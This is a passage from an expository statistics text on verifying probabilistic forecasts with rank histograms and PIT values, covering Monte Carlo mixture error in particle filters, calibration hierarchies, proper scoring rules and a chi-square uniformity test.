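This quantity never falls as K rises and never exceeds the true divergence. It never falls because removing one of K + 1 simulated observations at random gives the count for K draws. A count of n drops to n − 1 with probability n/(K + 1) and otherwise stays the same. This random step keeps a uniform count uniform, and applying the same random step to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The quantity never exceeds the true divergence because each bar is an average of r and, since f is convex, f of an average is never more than the average of f.

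For the forecast with half the right spread, the values are as follows.

| K | Area between densities, from the counts | Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| True value | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Seven draws recover five sixths of the area but only a fifth of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Much of the divergence comes from outcomes far out in the tails, where r is very large, and the blur averages those values with the moderate ones nearby.

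How fast the gap shrinks depends on how smooth r is. If r is continuous on the whole PIT scale, including its ends, and f is not too steep over the values r takes, the gap shrinks to zero. If r also has a continuous second derivative, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. The guarantee is weaker for rougher ratios. If changes in r are at most proportional to the distance in u raised to a power α, the guaranteed rate is (1/K)^(α/2). None of these rates applies to the narrow forecast, because its density ratio grows without limit in both tails.

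Stein and de Frutos tested the method with 10,000 outcomes and 10,000 draws from the forecast, averaging over ten runs. When the forecast had twice the right spread, which keeps r bounded, the counts recovered 80 per cent of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with K = 32 and practically all of it with K = 512. When the forecast was normal and the outcomes came from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, they recovered 21 per cent with K = 32 and 52 per cent with K = 512. In the Laplace case, they recovered 82 per cent of the area between the densities with K = 32 and nearly 100 per cent with K = 512. The method thus has more difficulty when a forecast understates the tails, which is the error a forecaster would most like to have measured properly.

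### How many draws to use

So far a larger K has brought only benefits. The cost appears once the probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of outcomes, because more bars share the same data. Stein and de Frutos bound the average error of the estimated divergence for N outcomes and a pool of M draws from the forecast:

average error ≤ c (K + 1) √(2π) (1/√N + 1/√M)

Here c is the steepest slope of f between 0 and K + 1. The simulated observations for every outcome come from the same pool. Reusing draws distorts the counts, as the previous section showed, and the term with M limits the distortion.

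The bound guarantees that the error goes to zero for a fixed K as N and M grow, but it is far too loose to use as a guide. For the area between the densities, c is 1, and with N = M = 10,000 and K = 64 the bound is 3.3, although the area can never exceed 2. In the experiments of that size, with a forecast mean one standard deviation off, the estimates varied between runs by only about 1 per cent of the true value. The bound does not apply to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the slope of t log t is infinite at zero.

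Sampling error can also make an estimate exceed the true divergence, although Dₖ itself never does. When the forecast's mean was off by half a standard deviation, estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with K = 512 were 4 per cent too high on average.

Stein and de Frutos prove that if K grows faster than √N but more slowly than N, the error due to blurring becomes negligible beside the sampling error. The proof assumes that F̂ is known exactly and that both r and f are smooth. For 10,000 outcomes, √N is 100, which suggests a K in the hundreds, although a theorem about limits can't determine K for any particular N. They advise using a moderate K, or starting with a small one and raising it once the coarse histogram has stabilised.

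That advice is for measuring the size of an error, and detecting one takes fewer draws. Even when the forecast is right, N independent counts have some unevenness by chance, and its standard deviation is about √(2K)/N on the scale used for the shares above. Dividing each share by √(2K) therefore indicates how easily an ordinary chi-square test detects a small error. For an error of degree 2, such as a wrong spread, the result is highest at K = 10 and only about half as high at K = 100. For a slope, it is highest at K = 2. A test for particular shapes, like the one Bröcker used for slopes and U-shapes, does not lose power this way, because extra bars add little noise to the few features it examines.

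## How a Monte Carlo mixture weakens the result

The counts are exactly uniform only if the simulated observations are drawn from the true distribution of the outcome. Many forecasters can't make such draws even when their model is perfect, because the distribution is an average over every possible hidden state or parameter value, and they can't compute that average exactly. They use a Monte Carlo mixture instead, so the counts are only approximately uniform. The size of the error depends on M, the number of mixture components, and on whether several simulated observations come from the same component.

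### Where the mixtures come from

A particle filter builds a new mixture at every time step. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, moves every particle forward by simulating the model's random dynamics, and each moved particle supplies one of the forecast's M components. When the observation arrives, the filter weights each particle by the density its component gave to the observed value. It then resamples the particles, drawing M of them with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. This tends to remove particles that fitted badly.

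In Bayesian prediction, the analyst usually uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to simulate M values of the model's unknown parameters from their posterior distribution, which is their distribution given the data. Each value gives a simple predictive distribution, and the forecast is the average of these M distributions. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, forecast quarterly US economic growth this way. Their model relates each quarter's growth to the previous quarter's, with random errors whose variance switches between two levels. Given one simulated set of parameters and variance levels, the forecast is a normal distribution. Each run of their algorithm supplied 40,000 such sets for each of 74 quarters, so a forecast could be an average of 40,000 normal distributions.

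Drawing from a mixture takes two steps. Suppose a filter tracks the temperature with five particles, at 11.9, 13.2, 14.1, 14.8 and 16.7 °C, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. We first pick a particle at random, say the one at 14.8, and then add a random thermometer error, say −0.6, to get a simulated observation of 14.2. Elvira and colleagues repeat both steps K times to get K simulated observations. They pick the particle independently each time, so the same one can come up more than once.

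### Two theorems about the particle filter

In their first paper, Elvira and colleagues prove that the counts become uniform as M grows. They treat the past observations as fixed and make three assumptions:

1. Whatever the state, the density of the next observation is positive everywhere and never exceeds some fixed limit.
2. That density changes smoothly with the observation, with a bounded derivative.
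3. The true predictive distribution does not have too much probability far out in its tails. The probability outside a certain interval, which widens slowly as M grows, must shrink at least as fast as M^(−η) for some positive number η.

Adding normal or Student's t noise to a function of the state satisfies the first two assumptions. The third holds for exponential-family distributions, such as the normal, and for many heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto and Lévy.

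The first theorem concerns the forecast itself. Take any bounded function of the observation, and compare its average under the mixture with its average under the true distribution. Then

|average under the mixture − average under the truth| ≤ C / M^r

where r is the smaller of η and a number that can be as close to 1/2 as one likes. C is random, because it depends on the particles, but it is finite with probability one and does not depend on M.

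The second theorem applies the bound for a slightly wrong forecast to the mixture. If the K simulated observations are drawn independently from the mixture, every count's probability is within ε of 1/(K + 1), and ε goes to zero as M grows. One step of the proof needs more care than before because the binomial probability of a count depends on the forecast's cumulative distribution function F̂, so the function being averaged changes with the mixture. Elvira and colleagues observe that the error in the first theorem depends on this function only through its largest absolute value, which is at most 1 for a probability. The error ε therefore shrinks at the same rate as the forecast error.

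When the tails are light, that rate is close to M^(−1/2), so halving the error takes about four times as many particles. Heavy tails slow the guaranteed rate. Suppose the probability of an observation more than a distance d from zero falls like d^(−5), as for a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The exponents in the proof give an r of just under 5/16 at best, so halving the guaranteed error takes about nine times as many particles.

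This slower rate is avoidable for the count. It arises because the proof bounds the whole area between the two density curves, while the count depends on the mixture only through F̂(Y). A lemma in the same paper implies that the average error of F̂(y) is at most c/√M at every point y, with the same constant c and no condition on the tails. The binomial probability of a count changes by at most K times the change in F̂(Y), so the error in P(A = n), averaged over the filter's random draws, is at most Kc/√M.

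### What the theorems leave out

None of these results says whether 500 particles are enough, because the constants are unknown. In their later paper, Elvira and colleagues bound the error of a filter that changes its number of particles from time to time. The bound has one term for the current number of particles and another for errors inherited from before the last change, which fade exponentially with time. In the simplest case the first term is

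C / (γ κ³ √M)

where γ is the smallest density that any state gives to an observation, and κ measures how quickly the hidden state forgets its past. If γ and κ were both 0.1 and C were 1, the term would be 10,000/√M. It bounds the error in the average of a function between −1 and 1, which can never exceed 2, so it would be uninformative for any M below 25 million. The proof also needs γ to be above zero, which rules out normal noise around a state that can be arbitrarily far away.

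The constant can also depend on the number of variables in the hidden state, as *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) notes about its own convergence theorem for a related filter. If the constant rises with the number of variables, so does the number of particles needed for a given error.

Successive counts also lose their independence, which Elvira and colleagues prove only for the exact predictive distribution. With a finite M, particles that are too low at one step tend to stay too low for a few more steps, which produces a run of high counts.

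### A Gaussian case

We can calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Let the hidden state be normal with mean 0 and variance 0.8, and let the observation be the state plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.2. The true predictive distribution is then normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the forecaster draws M independent states from their exact distribution. The mixture is the average of M normal distributions, each with variance 0.2 and centred on one of these states. Let K be 2.

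If the two simulated observations S₁ and S₂ come from different components, each is the sum of its own state and its own noise. S₁, S₂ and Y are then three independent draws from the true distribution, so the number of simulated observations below Y is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each.

With probability 1/M, both simulated observations come from the same component. They then share a state, so their covariance is 0.8. The count is 2 when S₁ − Y and S₂ − Y are both negative. Each difference has variance 2, and their covariance is 1.8, of which 0.8 comes from the shared state and 1 from the shared Y. Their correlation is therefore 0.9, and they are both negative with probability 1/4 + arcsin(0.9)/(2π), which is 0.428. Combining the two cases gives

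P(A = 2) = (1 − 1/M)/3 + 0.428/M = 1/3 + 0.095/M

By symmetry, a count of 0 has the same probability as a count of 2, which leaves 1/3 − 0.19/M for a count of 1. The histogram is slightly U-shaped, as if the forecasts were too narrow. With M = 10, the probabilities of counts 0, 1 and 2 are 0.343, 0.314 and 0.343.

A second calculation gives the same result. The probability of a count of 2 is the average of F̂(Y)². For a fixed value y, F̂(y) is an average of M independent terms, each with mean F(y), the true value. The mean of its square is therefore F(y)² plus 1/M times the variance of one term. The average of F(Y)² is 1/3, and the average variance of one term, found by numerical integration, is 0.095.

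With M = 100, a chi-square test at the 5 per cent level would need about 600,000 forecasts, each with newly drawn states, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error of this size.

A larger K makes it more likely that simulated observations share a component. Seven simulated observations form 21 pairs, and with M = 100 there is a 19 per cent chance that at least two of them come from the same component. Even so, each extreme count (0 or 7) has a probability of only about 0.127, compared with 0.125 for a correct forecast. The counts are uniform when no component repeats, so no count's probability can differ from 1/(K + 1) by more than the chance of a repeat, which is at most K(K − 1)/(2M). This bound holds for any model, normal or not, as long as the states are independent exact draws.

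### One mixture compared with the average over many

The excess of 0.095/M is an average over all the mixtures the forecaster might have drawn. The second theorem concerns a single mixture after the draw, where the error is larger. With M = 100, the average of the drawn states has a standard deviation of 0.09. If this average is 0.09 too high, so is the whole forecast, and the probability is about 0.36 for a count of 0 and about 0.31 for a count of 2. The next mixture is just as likely to be too low. Over many forecasts these errors largely cancel, leaving only the small excess at both ends.

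The table shows both errors for different shares of the variance. The last column gives the standard deviation of the probability of an end count across mixtures.

| Share of variance from the state | Excess in each end count, averaged over mixtures | Typical error for one mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.019/M | 0.13/√M |
| 50% | 0.052/M | 0.20/√M |
| 80% | 0.095/M | 0.26/√M |
| 95% | 0.13/M | 0.29/√M |

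Both errors grow with the share that comes from the state, because a larger share makes the components narrower and further apart. When that share is 80 per cent and M = 10,000, the typical error for one mixture is 0.0026, while the averaged excess is about 0.00001.

The difference matters to a forecaster who draws 100 states once and issues the same mixture every day. The errors then never cancel, and a mixture with a typical error would fail the chi-square test after about 2,000 forecasts instead of 600,000. Reusing the mixture is a milder version of reusing the same simulated observations for every forecast. When each forecast has a new mixture, the M^(−1/2) rate describes the error in a single forecast's count probabilities but greatly overstates the unevenness of the histogram.

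### Using each component at most once

In the Gaussian case, the averaged error comes entirely from simulated observations that share a component, so the forecaster can remove it by picking components without replacement. Each simulated observation then comes from its own independently drawn exact state, so it is an exact draw from the true predictive distribution. The K simulated observations and Y are independent draws from the same distribution, and the count is therefore exactly uniform whenever M ≥ K. A given mixture still has an error of order M^(−1/2), but these errors average to zero.

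However, such a count can't show whether M is large enough. In the extreme case of M = 1 and K = 1, the forecast is a single normal distribution with variance 0.2, centred on a random state. The distance from its centre to the outcome has variance 1.8, so its standard deviation is three times what the forecast implies. The outcome falls in the forecast's lowest tenth 33 per cent of the time, and in its highest tenth just as often. Yet the one simulated observation is an exact draw from the true distribution, so counts of 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2.

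Picking without replacement is therefore suitable for testing the model, where the mixture is only used to simulate from the model. To test the mixture itself, it is better to pick with replacement and use a larger K.

Users of Bayesian models often simulate one value from each parameter draw, which uses every component exactly once. Krüger and colleagues mention that some forecasters simulate several values per parameter draw, and those values share a component. Parameter draws from a Markov chain are also correlated, so different components are not quite independent. But seven draws picked at random from a chain of 40,000 are usually hundreds of steps apart. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) avoids the correlation by using a method that produces independent draws.

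### Why a real filter is not exactly uniform

The particles in a real filter are not independent exact draws, so even picking without replacement does not make the count exactly uniform. One cause is that the weights must add up to 1, which makes each particle's chance of surviving depend on the others. For example, suppose in the Gaussian case that the filter has a single particle, the state keeps the same value for two steps, and the first observation is 1. The true predictive distribution for the second observation is normal with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. But the lone particle has a weight of 1 however badly it fits, so the first observation has no effect on the filter. The simulated observation still comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and falls below the outcome 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. More particles reduce this distortion, but no finite number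 generally removes it.

Resampling also creates copies. In the same example with a large M, a given pair of new particles has the same parent with probability about 2.6/M, because resampling tends to duplicate the particles that fitted well. These copies count as different components but carry the same state, so picking components without replacement does not stop two simulated observations from sharing a state. If the state changes between steps, the copies move apart but remain correlated for a while.

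Because the particles interact, the usual central limit theorems for independent samples do not apply, as *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* points out. *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) bounds the effect of this interaction by comparing the joint distribution of q of the M particles with that of q independent draws from the exact distribution. The probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most c × q²/M, where the constant c can differ between time steps.

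Simulating one observation from each particle can't increase this difference. So if K simulated observations come from K different particles, no count's probability can be off by more than cK²/M. With a real filter the counts are no longer exactly uniform, but the error, averaged over the filter's random draws, is still of order 1/M. The constant is again unknown, although the paper's exact calculations for a model with finitely many states follow the 1/M pattern. The paper's bounds also suggest that particles become nearly independent of earlier ones after a number of steps proportional to log M, which would limit how long an error in the mixture can link successive counts.

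### Averaging the distribution functions instead

If each component's cumulative distribution function has a formula, the check needs no simulated observations. In their later paper, Elvira and colleagues propose the statistic

B = (1/M) × [F(Y | x₁) + … + F(Y | x_M)]

where F(Y | x) is the probability that the component for state x gives to values below Y. B is the mixture's own PIT value. One can test whether B is uniform between 0 and 1, or compare the averages of B, B² and higher powers with 1/2, 1/3 and so on. B takes M evaluations per forecast, so its cost grows in proportion to M, as the filter's own cost does. The calculation is easy when the observation is a function of the state plus normal noise, but it may be impossible when the components can only be simulated.

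As K grows, A/K approaches B. In a filter with 16,384 particles, Elvira and colleagues measured an average gap between the two of 0.118 for K = 7, 0.031 for K = 100 and 0.004 for K = 5,000. These figures agree with the binomial distribution, which implies an average gap of about 0.31/√K when B is uniform.

B removes the noise that comes from using only K draws, but it keeps the error in the mixture. In the Gaussian case, B has the correct mean of 1/2, but its mean square is 1/3 + 0.095/M, which equals the probability of a count of 2 when the forecaster picks two components with replacement. B is therefore slightly too often near 0 or 1, and with M = 10 its variance is 0.093 instead of 0.083. Raising K does not correct this, because A/K approaches the mixture's PIT value instead of the true one. Elvira and colleagues prove that B approaches the true PIT value as M grows, under nearly the same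 three assumptions as before and again without a usable constant. In their simulations B was sensitive to prediction errors, so an algorithm that relied on it used more particles.

Krüger and colleagues compare the same two ways of using a set of parameter draws: averaging the components' distribution functions and simulating one value from each component. They measure the error by the average increase it causes in the continuous ranked probability score. For any predictive distribution with a finite mean, both methods approach the exact distribution as M grows, provided that the Markov chain converges to the posterior. Krüger and colleagues do not prove how fast this happens, and they explain that such results tend to need conditions that are hard to verify.

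Their simulations favour averaging the distribution functions. The exact predictive distribution was a Student's t with 14 degrees of freedom, and they ran each method 1,000 times. Averaging the distribution functions over only 150 draws gave a lower median error than fitting a smooth curve to 20,000 simulated values. The unsmoothed values did about as well as the smooth curve. In the forecasts of economic growth, averaging the distribution functions also gave the scores that varied least between 16 runs of the algorithm.

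Such a large advantage depends on the components being alike. In this simulation every component was a normal distribution centred on zero and only the spread differed, so a single component was a fair approximation to the mixture. In the Gaussian case with 80 per cent of the variance from the state, the components have different centres. One simulated value from each of the M components estimates F(Y) with an average squared error of 0.167/M, compared with 0.095/M for B. Averaging the distribution functions is then only as accurate as using 1.8 times as many draws. When the state supplies 20 per cent of the variance, it is as accurate as using nearly nine times as many.

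## Why a flat histogram over many forecasts does not prove each one right

If one predictive distribution is compared again and again with outcomes from one true distribution, uniform counts for every K prove that the two distributions are equal. Real archives are different. Tuesday's forecast meets a single temperature, and Wednesday's forecast, issued in other weather, meets another. The histogram pools these single counts, so each bar estimates an average over T forecasts:

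(1/T) × [P(A₁ = n) + … + P(A_T = n)]

where A₁ to A_T are the counts for the individual forecasts. A flat histogram is evidence that this average is close to 1/(K + 1) for every n. The separate terms can still lie well above and below it, and a larger K does not pull them apart.

### Three forecasters with flat histograms

The earlier comparison of an ideal forecaster with one who relies on the long-run record comes from a simulation that Gneiting and colleagues designed to show this weakness. Each day the simulation draws μ, the part of the outcome that can be known in advance, from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), which is also the ideal forecast.

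The long-run forecaster, whom they call climatological, issues N(0, 2) every day. The counts are not only uniform but also independent, because nature draws a new μ each day. To see what the pooling hides, call a day warm if μ is above zero. Given the outcome Y, μ is normal with mean Y/2 and variance 1/2, so the probability that the day was warm is Φ(Y/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That is also the forecast's PIT value, u. Half of all days are warm, so on warm days u has density 2u instead of 1, and

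P(A = n | warm day) = 2(n + 1) / [(K + 1)(K + 2)]

With K = 7, the probabilities rise from 1/36 for a count of 0 to 8/36 for a count of 7. On cold days they fall from 8/36 to 1/36. The average of the two probabilities is 1/8 for every count.

The unfocused forecaster sees μ but blurs it. A coin toss sets τ to 1 or −1, and the forecast is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1). When τ = 1, the lowest tenth of the forecast ends at a distance x from μ, where

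½ [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = 0.1

The outcome falls below that point with probability Φ(x), which is 17.4 per cent. When τ = −1, the whole forecast is one unit lower, so its lowest tenth ends at x − 1, and the outcome falls there with probability Φ(x − 1), or 2.6 per cent. These two probabilities average 10 per cent, by the equation that defined x. The same argument works for any probability in place of 0.1, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

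Hamill described a third case in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. In the version by Gneiting and colleagues, a master forecaster gives each day's task to one of three students at random. One student issues N(μ + ½, 1), another N(μ − ½, 1), and the last N(μ, 1.69), with a standard deviation of 1.3. The normal distribution gives the share of outcomes in each part of their forecasts:

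| Student's forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit too high | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Half a unit too low | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Too wide | 4.8% | 25.8% | 4.8% |
| All three pooled | 10.1% | 20.4% | 10.1% |

The two biased students together produce a shallow U, with 12.7 per cent of outcomes in each end tenth, although both have the right spread. The hump in the third student's histogram almost cancels this U. The cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values departs from uniform by at most 0.0032. A chi-square test on a ten-bar PIT histogram would need about 50,000 forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this departure. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000, and the histograms of all four forecasters looked flat.

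### From an ideal forecast down to uniform counts

Statisticians distinguish several properties of forecasts that a flat histogram tends not to separate. The strongest is being ideal, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* defines relative to a set of information. The climatological forecast is ideal relative to an empty set of information, while the unfocused forecast is not ideal relative to any set.

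Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, defined a weaker property, auto-calibration, which refers only to the forecast itself. Among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a distribution F, the outcomes must follow F:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y

An ideal forecast is always auto-calibrated, but the converse is false. If a forecaster sees μ and still issues N(0, 2), the forecast is auto-calibrated but not ideal, because it ignores μ.

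Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic calibration (uniform PIT values) and marginal calibration, which means that the average of all the forecasts equals the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Neither of these weaker properties implies the other. The unfocused forecasts have uniform PIT values but are not marginally calibrated, because their average has variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2. A sign-reversed forecaster who issues N(−μ, 1) is marginally calibrated, because μ and −μ have the same distribution, but the PIT values are not uniform: 28 per cent of outcomes fall in the forecast's lowest tenth and another 28 per cent in its highest.

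| | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's | Sign-reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, given μ | no | no | no | no |
| Auto-calibrated | yes | no | no | no |
| Probabilistically calibrated | yes | yes | almost | no |
| Marginally calibrated | yes | no | no | yes |

A forecaster can even pass both of the weaker tests without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved it with an example that amounts to dividing the temperature scale into a cool, a mild and a warm band of equal width. Within each band every temperature is equally likely. The forecaster issues three different forecasts, each a third of the time:

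| Forecast chances (cool, mild, warm) | True chances | Outcomes in each quarter of the PIT scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 25%, 25% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but their PIT values are uniform overall because each column of the last part averages 25 per cent. The forecast and true chances of each band also both average one third.

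Testing auto-calibration directly would settle the matter, but a forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call such a test very difficult, if not impossible, for real-valued outcomes. They discuss several intermediate properties, such as threshold calibration. This requires, for example, that the temperature stay at or below 20 °C on 30 per cent of the days when the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of that. In the three-band example, a threshold in the middle of the mild band reveals the fault, because the first forecast gives a 62.5 per cent chance of a lower temperature and the true chance is 55 per cent. But a thorough check needs a separate diagram for every threshold. Uniform PIT values guarantee auto-calibration only when the outcome has just two possible values, such as rain or no rain.

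Resin and colleagues warn that uniform counts support the distribution behind the simulated observations, and that a few draws are a poor substitute for that distribution. Suppose someone draws seven values from the correct distribution and uses them as the forecast, treating each as equally likely. The counts are uniform, but the outcome lies outside the range of the draws a quarter of the time, and this forecast gives those outcomes zero probability.

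### Splitting the counts

Instead of pooling all the forecasts, one can draw separate histograms for winter and summer, or for high and low forecasts. Meteorologists call these stratified rank histograms, and Bröcker values them because they give a more detailed picture of different forecasting situations. If a forecast is ideal relative to the information that defines the groups, the counts are uniformly distributed within every group.

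*Rank Histogram*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software `scores`, adapts Hamill's example by replacing his students with places. Forecasts for a city are too low, those for a hill are too high, and those for a valley are too wide. When the three places have equal weight, the pooled histogram is almost flat. Giving the city ten times the weight of the others produces the slope expected from forecasts that are too low, and giving the valley that weight instead produces a hump.

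Splitting is harder when nothing labels the faulty forecasts. Forecast spread identifies Hamill's third student, but the other two students' forecasts look alike. Splitting by the forecast's mean helps here. Since values of μ near zero are the most common, a high forecast is more likely to come from the student who aims too high. Among these two students' forecasts with means above zero, 69 per cent come from that student, and 16 per cent of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution but only 9 per cent in the highest. The same split gives 13 and 7 per cent for the unfocused forecaster.

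The climatological forecaster always issues the same forecast, so splitting the counts by forecast cannot reveal the problem. Revealing it requires outside information about μ, such as which days are warm. Among 400 warm days, we should see about 89 counts of 7 and 11 counts of 0. Real forecasts can also pass the pooled test and fail a conditional one. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (2020) tested a quantile forecast for Nuremberg, which gives a level that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. It found evidence against the forecast's reliability, but none against its unconditional reliability.

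The groups must depend only on information available before the outcome. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) warn against selecting cases by what happened, such as checking a forecaster only on days that turned out hot. This favours a forecaster who always predicts disaster, and it makes even a perfect forecaster's histogram uneven. Suppose we keep only the ideal forecaster's days when Y is above zero. For a PIT value of u, the outcome is μ + Φ⁻¹(u), which exceeds zero with probability u. The counts on those days therefore climb from 1/36 to 8/36, exactly as they do for the climatological forecaster on warm days, even though the forecasts are ideal.

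Selecting cases by their simulated observations can cause a similar error. Suppose K = 1, the forecast N(0, 1) is correct, and we select the cases in which the simulated observation is above zero. The outcome then exceeds the simulated observation only a quarter of the time, instead of half. Anyone who has only an ensemble should therefore use some members to define the groups and the others to count.

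Even a careful split reveals only faults that line up with it. Each extra split also leaves fewer counts per group.

### Looking for dependence on the past

Another option is to test successive counts for dependence, which would detect the climatological forecaster if μ changed slowly. If μ had a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next and K = 7, successive counts would have a correlation of 0.30, compared with the correlations of about 0.05 that chance alone produces over 400 days.

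The simulation draws μ independently each day, and the test detects no problem with the forecasts. That result is fair for the climatological forecaster, because past outcomes don't help predict the next one and N(0, 2) is the ideal forecast given only those outcomes. It is less fair for the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's students, who also pass because their errors come from new random choices each day.

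Mitchell and Wallis proposed calling forecasts completely calibrated if their PIT values are uniform and independent. Tsyplakov objected that this is enough only when the forecasts use just the past values of the series being forecast. If they also use a second series, such as pressure readings for a temperature forecast, independent PIT values do not show that the forecaster used those readings properly.

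Even within a single series, a forecast can pass practical tests while ignoring useful information in past values. In Tsyplakov's example, a formula turns today's value into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a large whole number and keeps only the fractional part. It then converts the result back into a normal value, shrinks it slightly and adds a small random shock. The series looks like unrelated standard normal values, and N(0, 1) passes the usual tests. But if the shock has a variance of 0.01, someone who knew the formula could forecast tomorrow's value with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Tsyplakov admits that the example is artificial.

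He also gives a general condition that covers both splitting and tests of dependence. In terms of counts, a forecast that is ideal relative to some information must satisfy

E[(I − 1/(K + 1)) × h] = 0

for every n and every function h of that information with a finite average, where I is 1 if the count is n and 0 otherwise. Setting h to 1 in winter and 0 in summer tests the winter counts, and setting it to yesterday's count tests for dependence. Any real test tries only a few choices of h.

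### Preferring the sharpest forecast

The advice of Gneiting and colleagues to prefer the sharpest calibrated forecasts puts their four forecasters in a sensible order:

| Forecaster | Average width of central 90% interval | Continuous ranked probability score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
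| Climatological | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

But "calibrated" has to mean more than uniform counts. They show this by constructing wrong forecasts that are sharper than the ideal ones. Suppose volatile and quiet days are equally common, and the outcome always has mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 on volatile days and 0.1 on quiet days. On volatile days the forecast is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.2. On quiet days it has the same shape at half the scale. About 20 per cent of outcomes fall in the forecast's lowest tenth on volatile days and almost none on quiet days. The counts are exactly uniform overall, yet the forecasts have an average variance of 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the ideal forecasts, so a user who chose the sharper forecasts would choose the wrong ones.

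Tsyplakov proves that the recommendation works if the forecasts are auto-calibrated, a property that is hard to check. Among all auto-calibrated forecasts based on the same information, the ideal one is the sharpest on average if the measure of sharpness comes from a proper scoring rule.

### Adding a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast F for an outcome y is

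E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second allows for the forecast's own spread.

Forecasts based on more information can score better even when their pooled counts are equally uniform. According to *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014), an ideal forecast based on more information has a better expected score unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives an example with three forecasters of a waiting time. Each is ideal given what they know, so all three have uniform counts, but their forecasts have variances of 6, 3 and 1.

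A flat histogram can be a misleading guide to forecast quality. In the scores tutorial, with K = 10 and 100,000 outcomes, the climatological forecaster had a flat histogram but a CRPS of 0.80. Four other forecasters saw μ but were off by 0.3 in the mean or by a factor of 1.3 in the standard deviation. Their histograms were visibly uneven, but they scored between 0.57 and 0.59, close to the ideal forecaster's 0.565.

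A single score doesn't explain what is wrong with a forecast, but one can take it apart. For a point forecast such as the mean, Gneiting and Resin write the average score as

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the penalty that relabelling the forecasts would remove, discrimination is the benefit of telling different situations apart, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. The overall score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Under squared error, the mean of the climatological forecast scores 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, and the mean of the ideal forecast scores 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. The mean of the sign-reversed forecast scores 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, but changing its sign would lower the score to the ideal forecaster's 1.

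Scores are better for comparing forecasters than for showing that one is right, because nobody knows the ideal score in practice. If every forecaster in a comparison ignores μ, the best score still goes to one that ignores it. Comparing the unfocused forecaster's average score with the average expected if its forecasts were correct would not reveal a problem either, because the two are equal. Each of its forecasts is an equal mixture of two mirror-image components, and the outcome always comes from one of them. Any score that treats errors in both directions alike therefore has the same average as it would if the outcome came from the whole mixture. For the CRPS both averages are 0.63, and only the ideal forecaster's 0.56 shows that a better forecast was possible.

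## Testing recorded counts for uniformity

Correct forecasts rarely produce a perfectly flat histogram, so a forecaster needs to know how much unevenness chance can explain. Suppose that 80 daily temperature forecasts, each with seven simulated observations, give these counts:

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 16 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 15 |

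Correct forecasts would give about 10 of each. The two end bars are the tallest, as they tend to be when forecasts are too narrow. Whether this departure from uniformity is statistically significant depends on the test. We assume for now that the forecasts are for one day ahead, so the counts are independent if the forecasts are correct.

### Pearson's chi-square test

Pearson's test squares the difference between each bar and its expected height, divides by the expected height, and adds up the results:

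X² = (36 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 25) / 10 = 8.4

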